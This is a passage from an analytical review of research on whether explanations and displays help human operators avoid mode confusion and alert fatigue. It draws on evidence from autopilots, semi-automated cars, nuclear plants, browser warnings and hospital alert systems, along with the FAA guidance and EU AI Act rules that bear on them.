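It also leaves out most of level 3. A driver who reads "Camera 70%" can't tell whether the car would have continued with a sensor range of 80 metres, or what it will do in 10 seconds. The formula behind the display could give a rough idea of how much the camera reading would have to change for the car to act differently, but only near the original conditions, and a list of percentages omits this. The SP-LIME extension selects a set of cases to give a broader picture of the model. Sanneman and Shah think this could help users predict what the model will do in new cases if someone chose the examples for that purpose, but might be unmanageable for very complex systems.

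### What the rules require

The US rule for autopilots on large airliners, *14 C.F.R. § 25.1329*, requires the design to minimise crew errors and confusion about what the system is doing. The system must indicate the current mode, any armed modes, and transitions and reversions between modes, and the position of a selector switch is not enough to do this.

The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (AC 25.1329-1C, 2014) describes one acceptable way to comply. The agency still lists it, including Change 2, as active. It says the mode display should convey what the system is doing, what it will be doing, and its targets, such as the selected altitude. In the terms used above, this is current state and forecast. The guidance gives altitude capture as an example of a mode that designers should display, because a pilot's actions may have different effects during the brief time it is active,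 which was the problem with the MD-88.

The FAA acknowledges that a mode display alone may not be clear or compelling enough, especially when the crew are busy, and advises adding an alert if a missed mode change would be dangerous. But it wants designers to limit sounds for mode changes to special cases, presumably to avoid too many chimes in the cockpit. It also says the display should make clear what the system will do when commands conflict, such as when a pilot selects a climb and then an altitude below the aircraft. If the automatic throttle engages by itself, for instance to prevent an unsafe speed, the FAA says the reason should be "clear and obvious" to the crew.

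Articles 13 and 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024 text) set requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that explains its output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system.

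Neither article lists the kinds of explanation an overseer should receive when making a decision, and a provider could arguably meet much of Article 13 with a good manual. Leue and colleagues cite an analysis by Walke and colleagues, who found the Act too abstract to yield specific explainability measures.

These requirements do not apply yet. EU lawmakers postponed them in an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include screening job applicants and triaging emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, briefing last updated 21 October 2026).

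Cars and aircraft are largely exempt even then. They fall under Section B of Annex I, which covers products with their own safety laws, and only the provisions named in the Act's Article 2(2) apply to that section. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains this in connection with machinery, which the 2026 amendment moved to Section B. For cars and aircraft, the EU must instead take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under their own safety laws.

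Technical standards could eventually settle what an adequate explanation is for the systems the Act does cover. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament, by October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on providers' quality management.

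## Whether explanations prevent mode confusion

The FAA's guidance and the EU's AI Act both assume that people supervise a system better if they understand what it is doing. Applied to mode confusion, the argument has four steps:

1. The operator becomes confused because of a false or missing belief about the automation.
2. An explanation can correct that belief.
3. The operator will take in the explanation before acting.
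4. The corrected belief will change what the operator does.

An explanation prevents an error only if all four steps hold. If each step held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, explanations would prevent about 41% of errors.

### Where the false beliefs come from

Someone with mode confusion has a false belief by definition. Identifying that belief as the cause is still useful, because it may be about how the automation works or about what it is currently set to do, and these call for different explanations.

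Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998), in *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, summarise an analysis of 184 reports that flight crews sent to a US safety database between 1990 and 1994. In every report, the automation had surprised the crew in a way that involved its modes. The analysts gave these causes:

| Cause | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Mistakes in entering the flight plan | 46% |
| A failure, such as faulty hardware or a database error | 34% |
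| Not noticing or anticipating a mode change | 20% |
| Insufficient knowledge of the system | 18% |
| Poor coordination between the pilots | 14% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because about 30% of the reports had more than one cause. An explanation of how a mode works would directly address only the 18%. Pilots who have mistyped part of the flight plan may already know how the mode works, and need to see what the computer will now do.

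The 18% may be too low, since pilots can't easily report a gap in their knowledge that they don't know about. Feary and colleagues also cite Wiener's survey of Boeing 757 pilots, in which about 55% agreed that the automation still surprised them, but only about 30% agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand. Some of the surprised pilots therefore thought they understood all the modes.

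### Better displays for pilots

Feary and colleagues then tried to correct pilots' beliefs. They had three groups of airline pilots fly a complete flight in an MD-11 simulator. One group first took a training program on the logic of the vertical guidance. Another took the same program and flew with a new mode display that described what the aircraft was doing instead of naming the control mode. The training improved pilots' performance, and adding the display improved it further. No group had the new display without the training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the display would help pilots who had never learned the logic.

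*Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display* (Vakil, 1996) tested a different display on airline pilots. The display drew the aircraft's vertical path and showed the current mode, the modes expected next and their consequences. Pilots handled certain types of problem better with it, and their overall understanding of the problems improved. It was not associated with better performance when another display already showed the relevant information explicitly, as we would expect if an explanation works by supplying a missing fact.

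These two studies are good evidence that explanations can correct pilots' beliefs. In both, though, the explanation was on a display that pilots could consult at any time. Pilots have to understand a message much faster when it arrives during an emergency.

### Messages just before the car brakes

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, compared three versions of such a message with no message. Sixty-four students drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator. They steered and controlled the speed themselves, but the car braked automatically if, for example, a pedestrian stepped into the road. Just before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", which told them how the car was acting. A second heard "Obstacle ahead", which told them why. A third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and the fourth heard nothing.

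Koo and colleagues recorded collisions, speeding, missed stop signs, traffic light violations, driving time and how often the car went over the edge of the road. The groups differed only in how often they went over the edge. Students who heard only how the car was acting did so most, an average of 2.81 times, while those who heard both how and why it was acting did so least, an average of 1.06 times. Among students who did not hear how the car was acting, hearing why made no difference to their driving.

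The message that led to the safest driving also left students feeling worst. They felt best when they heard only the reason, and they rated the car more highly when the message included a reason. A carmaker that chose messages based on what customers liked would therefore reject the one that led to the safest driving.

Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering, which the car never did for them. If so, an accurate message about braking misled drivers about what else the car would do. But the researchers didn't ask the drivers who they thought was responsible for steering. They also seem to have counted road-edge excursions over the whole drive, so the result doesn't show that anyone used the message to respond to a particular obstacle. With six independent measures, there is about a 6% chance that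 at least one would show a difference this strong by luck.

Some other evidence suggests that a short trigger cue can help at the moment of takeover. In an experiment by Wright and colleagues, drivers heard either "crosswalk ahead", "crosswalk ahead, scan for pedestrians" or just an instruction to take over. Those who heard only "crosswalk ahead" were the most likely to avoid a crash. The longer message gave more guidance but took longer to hear.

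### A reason given after the event

Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe several studies, including Wright's, in *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation*. In their own experiment, they waited until drivers had time to listen before giving them the reason for a takeover.

Forty-five people aged 22 to 28 used a simulated Level 3 car that could not handle curves with a radius below 230 metres, or fog in which visibility was below 40 metres. All the drivers read a manual that listed these limits among several others. They then drove 13 stretches of highway, many of which had both a curve and some fog, so it was hard to tell whether the curve or the fog had caused a takeover request. The car made a request on eight of these stretches, 10 seconds before it reached its limit.

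The drivers were split into three groups of 15. The first heard only "Take over!", repeated once. The second also heard a trigger cue, such as "Thick fog, take over!" The third heard the same trigger cue and, five seconds after switching the automation back on, a 10-second message giving the reason. After a foggy stretch, the message said that the car had difficulty recognising lanes and vehicles in thick fog when visibility was no more than 40 metres. These drivers waited an average of 35 seconds before switching the automation back on, so they heard the reason about 40 seconds after taking over, when the car was driving itself again and they were free to listen.

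On the 14th stretch, the car approached a sharp curve in clear weather and made no request. The automation switched off when it reached its limit, and a driver who did nothing would hit the guardrail about a second and a half later. Afterwards, the drivers took a test on whether the automation could handle each of the first 13 stretches.

| What drivers heard | Median test score (out of 13) | Took over before the automation switched off | Collided |
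|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 9 | 4 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Request with trigger cue | 12 | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Request with trigger cue, and the reason later | 13 | 12 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The trigger cue improved drivers' test scores but made little difference to what they did when the request failed. Adding the reason raised the median score by only one point, but most drivers who were told the reason took over in time.

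The wording of the test may explain this. It described the stretches with phrases such as "thick fog" and "sharp curve", which were also the trigger cues. A driver who remembered those phrases could score well without being able to recognise a curve too sharp for the car. The later message gave the actual limit of 230 metres, and road signs in the simulator showed how tight each curve was. Drivers in the third group could therefore compare each sign with the limit, and they had heard the explanation about curves four times.

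Across all 45 drivers, those with higher test scores tended to take over earlier, but the correlation was modest (0.35). Matsuo and colleagues note that the correlation does not show cause and effect, since driving skill or trust in the car might account for it.

The experiment is the best evidence here that an explanation can change what people do, because the drivers had to act on what they had learned without any prompt. But the study was small, the participants were young, and each driver faced only one critical event. The third group took over significantly earlier than the first, but the difference between the third and second groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The drivers also had no other task, so they could watch the road. A Level 3 driver reading email might know the limit equally well but miss the sign.

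An explanation given after the takeover works more like training than a warning. Matsuo and colleagues cite two studies in which drivers soon forgot what they had learned in advance, so an explanation at this point may have an advantage over ordinary training. In an earlier experiment by Körber and colleagues, drivers who heard an explanation 14 seconds after a takeover request felt they understood the system better, but the researchers did not check whether they did.

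### When awareness does not lead to action

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations that drivers had to use immediately. Forty-eight drivers sat in a simulated Level 2 car. Six times during the drive, the car gave no warning and failed to deal with a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an advertising board.

One group had no special display. A second saw coloured boxes, projected onto the view of the road, around everything the car had detected. A third saw a green line showing the car's planned path, and the fourth saw both. When the car failed, a pedestrian might have no box, or the green line might run through him.

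Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their situation awareness higher than did drivers who saw either no display or both the boxes and the green line. Adding the line evidently reduced the benefit of the boxes. The line mainly increased trust, with or without the boxes, even though the car failed in the same six places for everyone.

None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over successfully. Wang and colleagues did find an indirect effect, in which the displays raised awareness and more aware drivers were more successful. But the drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had ended, so success may have raised the ratings. A driver who had just avoided a pedestrian, for example, may well have concluded that she was paying attention. With only 12 drivers per display, the study could also easily have missed a moderate effect.

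The displays also could not alert the driver when the car missed a pedestrian, because the car had not detected its own error. The driver had to notice that a box was missing, which is much harder than noticing a new message. Several pilots in earlier studies had the same difficulty when an indication disappeared from the cockpit.

### Showing reliability or the driver's task

A car can also show its driver information about the mode throughout the journey. The designer then has to choose between describing the automation and telling the driver what to do.

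Tinga, Cleij and colleagues (2022) compared these two approaches in *Human machine interface design for continuous support of mode awareness*. They showed people simulated drives in an online video call and asked them to think aloud. One design continuously showed how reliable the automation was, leaving drivers to work out whether they needed to watch the road. The other showed the driver's current task and which other activities were allowed. Each design had versions with and without information about the next mode change, such as how soon it would come, what the new mode would be and the reason for the change.

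People found the display of reliability more understandable and usable than a direct instruction. Information about the next change also helped, and combining it with the reliability display worked best. The advance information did not overload people or make them rely too much on the automation.

This experiment measured which display people understood and preferred while sitting at a computer, but not whether they would look at the road at the right time. In a later paper, *Development and evaluation of a human machine interface to support mode awareness*, Tinga, van Zeumeren and colleagues (2023) cite studies in which drivers took over better or detected more hazards when the car told them their task. They nevertheless recommend nudging drivers towards the right behaviour rather than explicitly permitting activities such as working on a laptop. They also say that a car must continuously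 show its current mode and the time left in it.

Telling a driver how much time is left before the mode changes helps her for the same reason that a forecast helps a pilot in a cockpit. She can finish what she is doing and look up before the change, so she has time to take in any further explanation.

### Reviews of automation transparency

Researchers have run many more experiments on automation transparency, which test whether showing operators more about a system improves awareness and performance. Most don't measure mode confusion.

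Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 studies. Nine measured situation awareness, and they found either an improvement or no effect. Only two studies in the review found that transparency increased mental workload, while the others that reported on workload found no change or a reduction. The results for performance depended on the operator's job:

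- Operators who had to accept or reject a system's proposals usually made better decisions, with no increase in workload.
- Operators who supervised a system and could intervene generally did better too, though there were exceptions.
- For people who only monitored a system, the results were unclear, partly because few of these studies measured performance.

Supervising automation is the task closest to what pilots and drivers do, and some of the most relevant evidence on it comes from licensed nuclear operators. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with them. In two, the control room showed what the automation was doing next to the equipment concerned, with some additional displays and spoken messages. Operators had less mental workload and responded faster to problems. Their awareness improved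 only in the experiment where spoken messages told them why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

In the third experiment, an automated agent ran the start-up of the whole plant and had separate displays. Operators' awareness and workload did not change, but they detected fewer deviations in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators could not watch the plant and the agent at once, and that the new displays drew their attention away from the plant. An explanation can therefore make supervision worse even if it is accurate and the operators are experts.

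Twelve of the 17 reviewed studies used non-experts, such as students, and sample sizes across the 17 ranged from 10 to 176 people. In his later work on ships that avoid collisions automatically, summarised in his dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, Van de Merwe also found effects on awareness and task performance but none on workload.

Two meta-analyses of such results seem to disagree. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes one by Sargent and colleagues, in which transparency greatly improved accuracy, moderately improved speed and increased situation awareness. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

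The two findings are compatible, since ten studies may be too few to establish an improvement even if there is one. Sargent and colleagues also found that transparency made people depend more on the automation. If an aid is usually right, people can become more accurate by agreeing with it more often, without understanding it any better.

Results vary even among experiments that use the same task. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), people chose which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission, with advice from an aid that was sometimes wrong. More information about the advice made their decisions faster but no more accurate. When the researchers pooled these results with their earlier experiments on the same task, however, accuracy did improve with more information. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment on managing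 uncrewed vehicles in which more information improved accuracy, speed and workload, but telling people how confident the aid was did not make them more accurate.

In all these vehicle experiments, the aid presented a choice and waited for the person to answer. A pilot who is unaware of a mode change gets no such prompt. This difference is important because the evidence for transparency is strongest when people are prompted to choose.

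### Simplifying modes or explaining them

Some designers prefer to remove confusing modes rather than explain them. An explanation has to be much shorter than the logic it describes, and some logic can't be summarized accurately. Vakil, Hansman and Midkiff (2002), in *Impact of vertical situation information on vertical mode awareness*, examined the complex modes of modern autopilots and found that these systems lacked a consistent overall model. Engineers can't explain such a model to pilots if they don't have one themselves.

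The drivers in Matsuo's experiment had to learn only two limits, each of which fits into one sentence and has no exceptions. A similar message about an autopilot might need to mention the current mode, the armed modes, the target altitude and which pilot's flight director is on. Pilots would forget most of it, or remember a simpler rule that is usually true.

But designers can't remove every mode that might confuse someone. An aircraft has to climb, level off and descend, and these are different behaviours however the display labels them. Removing a mode may also give pilots more to do by hand. And a simpler design can introduce new surprises, as Rushby found when he repaired the MD-88 model.

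A reasonable test is to try to state what an operator needs to know about the mode in one or two true sentences. If that is possible, an explanation has a good chance of working. If the sentences need a list of exceptions, the designer should first try to remove those exceptions from the mode's logic, because an engineer has to simplify the logic only once, while thousands of operators would have to read and remember an explanation.

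### Operators who do not know to look

An operator who is sure of the mode has no reason to look for an explanation. Most of the Boeing 747 pilots who looked at a false mode display did not appear to notice that it was wrong, so better wording might not have helped them. Letting people ask for more information doesn't solve the problem. Tatasciore and colleagues' participants did no better when they could choose how much to see than when the amount was fixed. They asked for the fuller version on 41% of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult, but someone with mode confusion may not find the situation difficult and so may not ask.

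An explanation that interrupts the operator becomes an alert, and operators will learn to ignore it unless it comes only when they are likely to be wrong.

If a pilot sets a target altitude and then does something that makes the autopilot ignore it, the autopilot can detect that the two commands conflict without knowing what the pilot believes. A car can similarly detect that a driver has let go of the wheel in a mode that requires hands on it. But software can't detect a conflict with something it has failed to perceive, like the pedestrians in Wang's experiment. The objection therefore holds for failures the system has missed, but is weaker for conflicts between a person's commands.

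### Blended control

Some machines have no clear point at which control passes from one party to the other, because they combine the person's command with their own. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, argues that this can surprise operators and even turn two safe commands into a dangerous one. The usual method is a weighted average:

final command = K₁ × human's command + K₂ × machine's command

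Suppose a robot is heading for a pillar. The operator steers 20 degrees left to go round it, and the software steers 20 degrees right. Either command would be safe on its own, but if the system averages them with equal weight, the steering angle is zero and the robot drives into the pillar.

A display that read "shared steering" would be accurate but would not prevent the collision. To predict where the robot will go, the operator would have to know the software's intended direction and the current weights, which can change from moment to moment. No one could read that information quickly enough to steer by it.

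Designers often add a safeguard that ignores dangerous human commands. Trautman points out that this can override an operator who has information the machine lacks. In his hypothetical example, a robot is in a hallway full of people waiting for an elevator. The operator hears that the elevator is coming, knows that the crowd is about to move and steers straight ahead, but the software detects only a crowd and blocks the command.

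In his solution, the software considers several routes the person might intend and several the machine could take, then chooses the most likely combination. At the pillar, it would find that going left is also safe and follow the operator. The Rolland wheelchair similarly infers from the joystick which side of an obstacle the user wants to pass on.

Trautman supports his case with mathematical proofs and thought experiments but did not test any operators, so he has shown that averaging can produce unsafe commands, but not how often it confuses people. An explanation might still reduce the confusion. For example, an operator who felt the joystick push back to the right would at least know that the software's command differed from their own. It would be better to stop averaging commands that point in opposite directions, since the operator would then have less to understand and the robot would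 miss the pillar.

### A message for the MD-88 captain

The MD-88 captain turned the vertical speed wheel a tenth of a second after the autopilot began to level off, unknowingly cancelling the level-off. He could have received an explanation at four different times.

Before the flight, the pilot could have learned that changing the vertical speed during ALT CAP removes the altitude limit. That rule is short enough to remember, and the MD-11 study suggests that training in the autopilot's logic helps. But he would have had to recall the rule at the right moment during a busy climb, months or years later, and to know that the autopilot had just entered ALT CAP.

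Once the mode had changed, any message would have come too late to stop the pilot. A warning would have had to start earlier, but he had pressed the previous button only three seconds before the change, and even the short spoken cues in Matsuo's experiment took four seconds. The autopilot could have given a longer warning before every level-off, but pilots adjust the vertical speed at that moment so rarely that nearly all of these warnings would be useless.

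A message that appeared as the captain turned the wheel would have come too late to prevent the error but early enough to keep the aircraft from passing its target altitude. The aircraft was then about 900 feet below the target and, even at 4,000 feet per minute, would have needed about 13 seconds to reach it. "No altitude limit", spoken aloud or shown with a chime, takes a second or two to take in, and the captain could then have pressed altitude hold or armed the capture again. He was watching his altitude and reacted quickly when he passed 5,000 feet, so he would probably have acted on the message. The autopilot would give the message only when a pilot's command had cancelled a level-off in progress, so it would be rare and pilots would have little opportunity to learn to ignore it.

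After the aircraft had levelled off, a message could have corrected the pilot's belief that the capture had never armed. Without it, he might have drawn the wrong lesson, such as to press the button more firmly next time.

The "no altitude limit" message is therefore the only one of the four that would probably have kept him from climbing through 5,000 feet. Leveson and Palmer's change to the autopilot would also have prevented the climb, without any message, so it is the better remedy for this error. The message would still be useful wherever the redesigned autopilot could lose its altitude limit, as in the case Rushby found.

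## Whether explanations prevent alert fatigue

Unlike the proposed "no altitude limit" message, which would be rare, hospital alerts can appear thousands of times a year, and most call for no action, so an explanation has far more to overcome. The case for adding one has three steps:

1. People dismiss useful alerts because they cannot tell them from useless ones.
2. An explanation lets them tell the difference.
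3. Reading it takes less time than it saves.

The first step describes distrust well. A doctor who assumes that an allergy warning is yet another record of nausea might reconsider if it listed "throat swelling after penicillin". But habituated people may not read that far, and the Australian junior doctors who dismissed alerts as soon as they recognised the title would not.

### What an explanation has to achieve

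The example detector gave 5,090 alerts, of which 95 (1.9%) were true. If an explanation lets people recognise 90% of the true alerts and 80% of the false ones, they will judge about 85 of the true alerts to be true, but also 999 of the 4,995 false ones. Only about 8% of the alerts they judge to be true will really be true.

The calculation is simpler with odds. Let t be the share of true alerts that people recognise as true, and s the share of false alerts that they recognise as false. Then

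odds after reading = odds before reading × t / (1 − s).

In this example the explanation multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5, from about 1 to 53 to about 1 to 12. For half of the alerts that people take seriously to be true, they would have to recognise 98.3% of the false ones. The same explanation achieves much more when fewer of the alerts are false to begin with:

| Share of all alerts that are true | Share that are true among those people judge to be true |
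|---|---|
| 1.9% | 8% |
| 16% | 46% |
| 50% | 82% |

Whether explanations save time depends on how many alerts people checked without them. If each explanation takes 10 seconds to read and each check on a patient takes a minute, reading all 5,090 explanations takes 14 hours. A nurse who used to check every alert, and so did not have alert fatigue, can now skip about 4,000 checks, which saves 67 hours of checking. A colleague who dismisses nearly every alert at a glance has almost no checks to skip. For him, the explanations add 14 hours of reading and 18 hours of checks, but he catches about 85 dangers that he would otherwise have missed.

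That is about 23 minutes of work for each danger, which a hospital should gladly accept. The colleague may disagree, because he has to read about 54 explanations for every true alert. Most of them will confirm his belief that the alerts are useless, so he may soon stop reading the explanations too.

In security centres, AI agents investigate suspicious events and write out their reasoning for an analyst to review. According to Conklin and colleagues, this reasoning already arrives faster than anyone can read it. A team that receives 4,484 alerts a day would need more than 12 hours to spend even 10 seconds on each. For submarines, Conklin and colleagues propose that the software show a busy crew only the riskiest step of the reasoning, and only for the most serious cases. They have not yet tested this on operators. They also cite a study by Singh and colleagues of analysts who used a language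 model in a working security centre. The analysts used it mainly to make sense of events, not to reach a verdict, and Singh and colleagues advised showing them evidence instead of recommendations.

### Alarms that state how likely they are to be true

A confidence level is an explanation that takes almost no time to read. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed "likelihood alarms", which have more than one level of alert. For example, a yellow light might mean that a fault is possible, and a red light that one is almost certain.

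*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared a likelihood alarm, which has red and yellow alerts, with an ordinary alarm in a simulated chemical plant. Participants did sums to order chemicals while an automatic system inspected containers and raised an alert if it suspected a fault. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) gives the response rates. With the ordinary alarm, participants responded to about 70% of alerts, which were true 43% of the time. With the likelihood alarm, they responded to 99% of red alerts, which were true 88% of the time, and to 31% of yellow alerts, which were true 29% of the time.

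Participants with the likelihood alarm responded to only 47% of alerts overall, so their override rate was higher even though they made better decisions. When participants could check alerts against the raw data, only those with the ordinary alarm did worse at their sums.

Wiczorek and colleagues then gave each of 44 students one of three alarms. All three raised 68 alerts for every 100 containers, but they differed in how many colours they used. The students had five seconds to decide whether to repair a container, using only the alarm.

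| Colours of alert | Number of alerts (share true) | Alerts that students responded to |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 68 (43%) | 38 |
| Red | 16 (88%) | 16 |
| and yellow | 52 (29%) | 12 |
| Red, | 16 (88%) | 16 |
| amber | 18 (50%) | 12 |
| and yellow | 34 (18%) | 1 |

These figures imply that needless repairs fell from about 22 with one colour to about 9 with three. The number of faults students missed did not fall significantly, and a missed fault is usually more dangerous than a needless repair.

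Students whose alarm used three colours almost completely ignored the yellow alerts. Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that these students were treating it as an ordinary alarm with a stricter threshold, in which case raising the threshold of an ordinary alarm might work as well. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey tested this in *Do we really need more stages?* (2019) by adding an ordinary alarm with a strict threshold to the comparison. It detected fewer faults than the other alarms did, but people responded to its alerts so consistently that they still missed the fewest faults.

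This supports the earlier calculation that people might act on more dangers if a detector gave fewer alerts. However, 30% of the containers in these experiments had faults, and students lost the same number of points for a missed fault as for a needless repair. In a hospital, where emergencies are rarer and missing one can be fatal, a strict alert threshold would be harder to justify. The sessions were also too short to show how people respond after months of alerts.

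Stating the likelihood may even do harm when people can examine the evidence themselves. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), students looked for weapons in X-ray images of luggage with help from software that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Students using the 90% version were worse at telling dangerous bags from safe ones when they saw graded messages such as "Warning" and "Possible safe" than when they saw only "Danger" or "Safe". With the graded messages, they also did worse than the software alone (d′ of 1.87 against 2.56). Perhaps the hedged messages led them to overrule advice that was usually right. Only six students were tested at each level of accuracy, so this result needs repeating.

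### Understanding a warning and obeying it

A better explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a warning to change what people do. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, redesigned the warning that Google's Chrome browser shows when it cannot establish a private connection to a website. An attacker on the network can trigger this warning, but so can a badly configured website.

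The old text said that the site's security certificate came from an organisation the computer did not trust. The new text was headed "Your connection is not private" and said that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords. Felt and colleagues hoped the new text would help people understand where the threat came from, which data was at risk and how likely a false alarm was.

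A survey with 7,537 responses tested the wording. One question asked what might happen to people who ignored the warning while checking their email. With the new text, 49.2% correctly answered that a hacker might read the email, up from 37.7% with the old text. But the question had only two possible answers, so people who guessed would have done as well. When the warning concerned a bank's website, 18% correctly picked bank statements as the data at risk, the same as with the old text.

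Felt and colleagues then showed different versions to people using test releases of Chrome and recorded how often they turned back:

| Text | Design | Warnings that people obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text alone made almost no difference. The new design had a bright blue button for going back and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced", so people could see which choice Google recommended without reading anything. After Google released the grey version to all users, the share of warnings that people obeyed rose from 37% to 62%, and was still 61% several months later.

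The new text barely improved understanding, so the experiment shows how hard it is to write an explanation that people understand, but not what such an explanation would achieve. To keep the text short and simple, Felt and colleagues had to leave out details that might have helped people judge the risk. In earlier research they cite, Chrome users made half their decisions about these warnings within 2.1 seconds, which leaves little time to read such details.

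Obeying a warning is also not always right. Chrome's reports did not record which warnings came from real attacks, so the new design may have turned many people away from harmless websites. It made people more cautious in general, but probably no better at telling true warnings from false ones. Most users saw at most one of these warnings a month, so the lasting improvement is weak evidence about people who see dozens of alerts a day. A hospital that made every alert harder to dismiss would slow its doctors down dozens of times a day, usually without benefit.

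### What intensive-care staff say about explanations

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care and showed them a prototype that predicts patient deterioration up to eight hours ahead. The prototype lists the three factors that contributed most to each prediction. For each patient, the staff saw two of these lists, produced by two methods of explaining the same prediction. For one patient, the vital sign that had set off the alarm was the top factor on one list but missing from the other.

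This disagreement did not trouble the staff much, because they would examine the patient anyway. Six of the 14 said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse said she would take the alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". The staff warned that too many false alerts would destroy their trust and cause alarm fatigue.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter more to junior staff and in complicated cases. They also conclude that explanations matter most when people first decide whether to trust a tool, and less once they have seen how well it performs. If so, explanations help least after long exposure, which is when alert fatigue develops. That seems plausible, but none of the 14 participants had worked with an AI tool of this kind, so they were predicting how their needs would change.

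The staff interviewed also saw no false alerts, which matter most for alert fatigue. The interviews therefore could not test whether an explanation helps a nurse recognise a false alert, as it is supposed to, for instance by showing that the alarm rests on a blood pressure reading taken while the patient was moving. The staff asked for explanations that were short, optional and based on trends in the patient's condition, and several wanted to know how certain the prediction was.

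### Saying less

If an explanation takes too long to read or hear, a system can leave out what the person already knows. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, tested this with 114 people who monitored four simulated drones. The screen showed 24 changing numbers, such as battery levels and altitudes, with no colours to mark dangerous values. During each 17-second scene, three or four values became critical, and participants had to click on them. A briefing beforehand covered either most or only a few of the problems to come.

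One group's assistant announced each problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low", in the order the problems arose. Once its speaking time ran out, it could only beep. The other group's assistant planned its alerts around what the briefing had covered. If participants already expected trouble with drone 3's battery, it could say just "battery low" and use the time saved to announce something they did not expect.

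| Briefing | Problems detected with full alerts | Problems detected with adapted alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Covered few of the problems | 74.5% | 86.0% |
| Covered most of the problems | 82.4% | 85.7% |
| All scenes | 78.5% | 85.8% |

The difference was statistically significant overall and when the briefing covered few problems, but not when it covered most of them. After a shortened alert, participants' first click was correct 92.7% of the time, and they found the problem about half a second sooner than after a full alert, counting from when the assistant began to speak. Shortened alerts lasted 1.7 seconds on average, and full ones 2.8 seconds. Participants did not find the adapted alerts more demanding, though one complained that "only partly providing an answer slowed me down".

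Better choice of alerts may explain more of the improvement than shorter wording does. Over the 20 scenes, the adaptive assistant gave 49 alerts, which were shorter on average, while the full-alert assistant gave 40. The adaptive assistant announced 94% of the problems that the briefing had left out, and the full-alert assistant announced 38%. By the last part of each scene, the full-alert assistant had run out of speaking time and announced none of the new problems. Das and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of shorter wording from the effects of choosing and timing alerts differently. An assistant that gave full alerts but skipped the problems people already expected might have done nearly as well.

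The adaptive assistant also had access to the exact contents of the briefing, an advantage a real one would lack. A hospital computer would have to infer what a nurse had noticed or remembered, and an error could leave her with an alert she couldn't interpret. Both assistants gave only true alerts, and sessions lasted about 40 minutes, so the experiment tested how to use limited attention rather than whether saying less prevents alert fatigue.

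### Explanations for the people who design alerts

Explanations can also reduce useless alerts if they go to the people who write the alert rules. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, using nearly three million alerts from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Clinicians had accepted 12.3% of them.

The researchers trained a model to predict whether a clinician would accept an alert, using details such as the patient's diagnoses, the department and the clinician's job. They then used explanation methods to turn the model's patterns into simple rules. One rule was that clinicians seldom accept a warning about anti-inflammatory drugs in pregnancy if the patient is on the postpartum ward. These patients have already given birth, so the suggestion was to stop showing the warning there.

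This process produced 1,727 suggestions. The researchers counted 96 as helpful, either because the hospital had already made much the same change (76) or because clinicians agreed with the suggestion in interviews (20). These would have removed 278,807 alerts, or 9.3% of the total. Two alerts, a reminder to record that a patient had arrived in bed and one about unfinished medication lists, account for 92% of that reduction. If clinicians kept accepting the same alerts, the acceptance rate would rise only from 12.3% to about 13.6%. Vanderbilt spent six months cleaning up its alerts during the study period, so a hospital that had not might gain more.

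The model learned which alerts clinicians dismiss, but a dismissed alert may still be useful. One suggestion was to stop showing certain mental health staff an urgent alert that a patient might be suicidal, because they seldom accepted it. Clinicians rejected this and said the staff might need retraining. If the hospital had applied every suggestion automatically, it would have changed its alert rules to fit some of its staff's bad habits.

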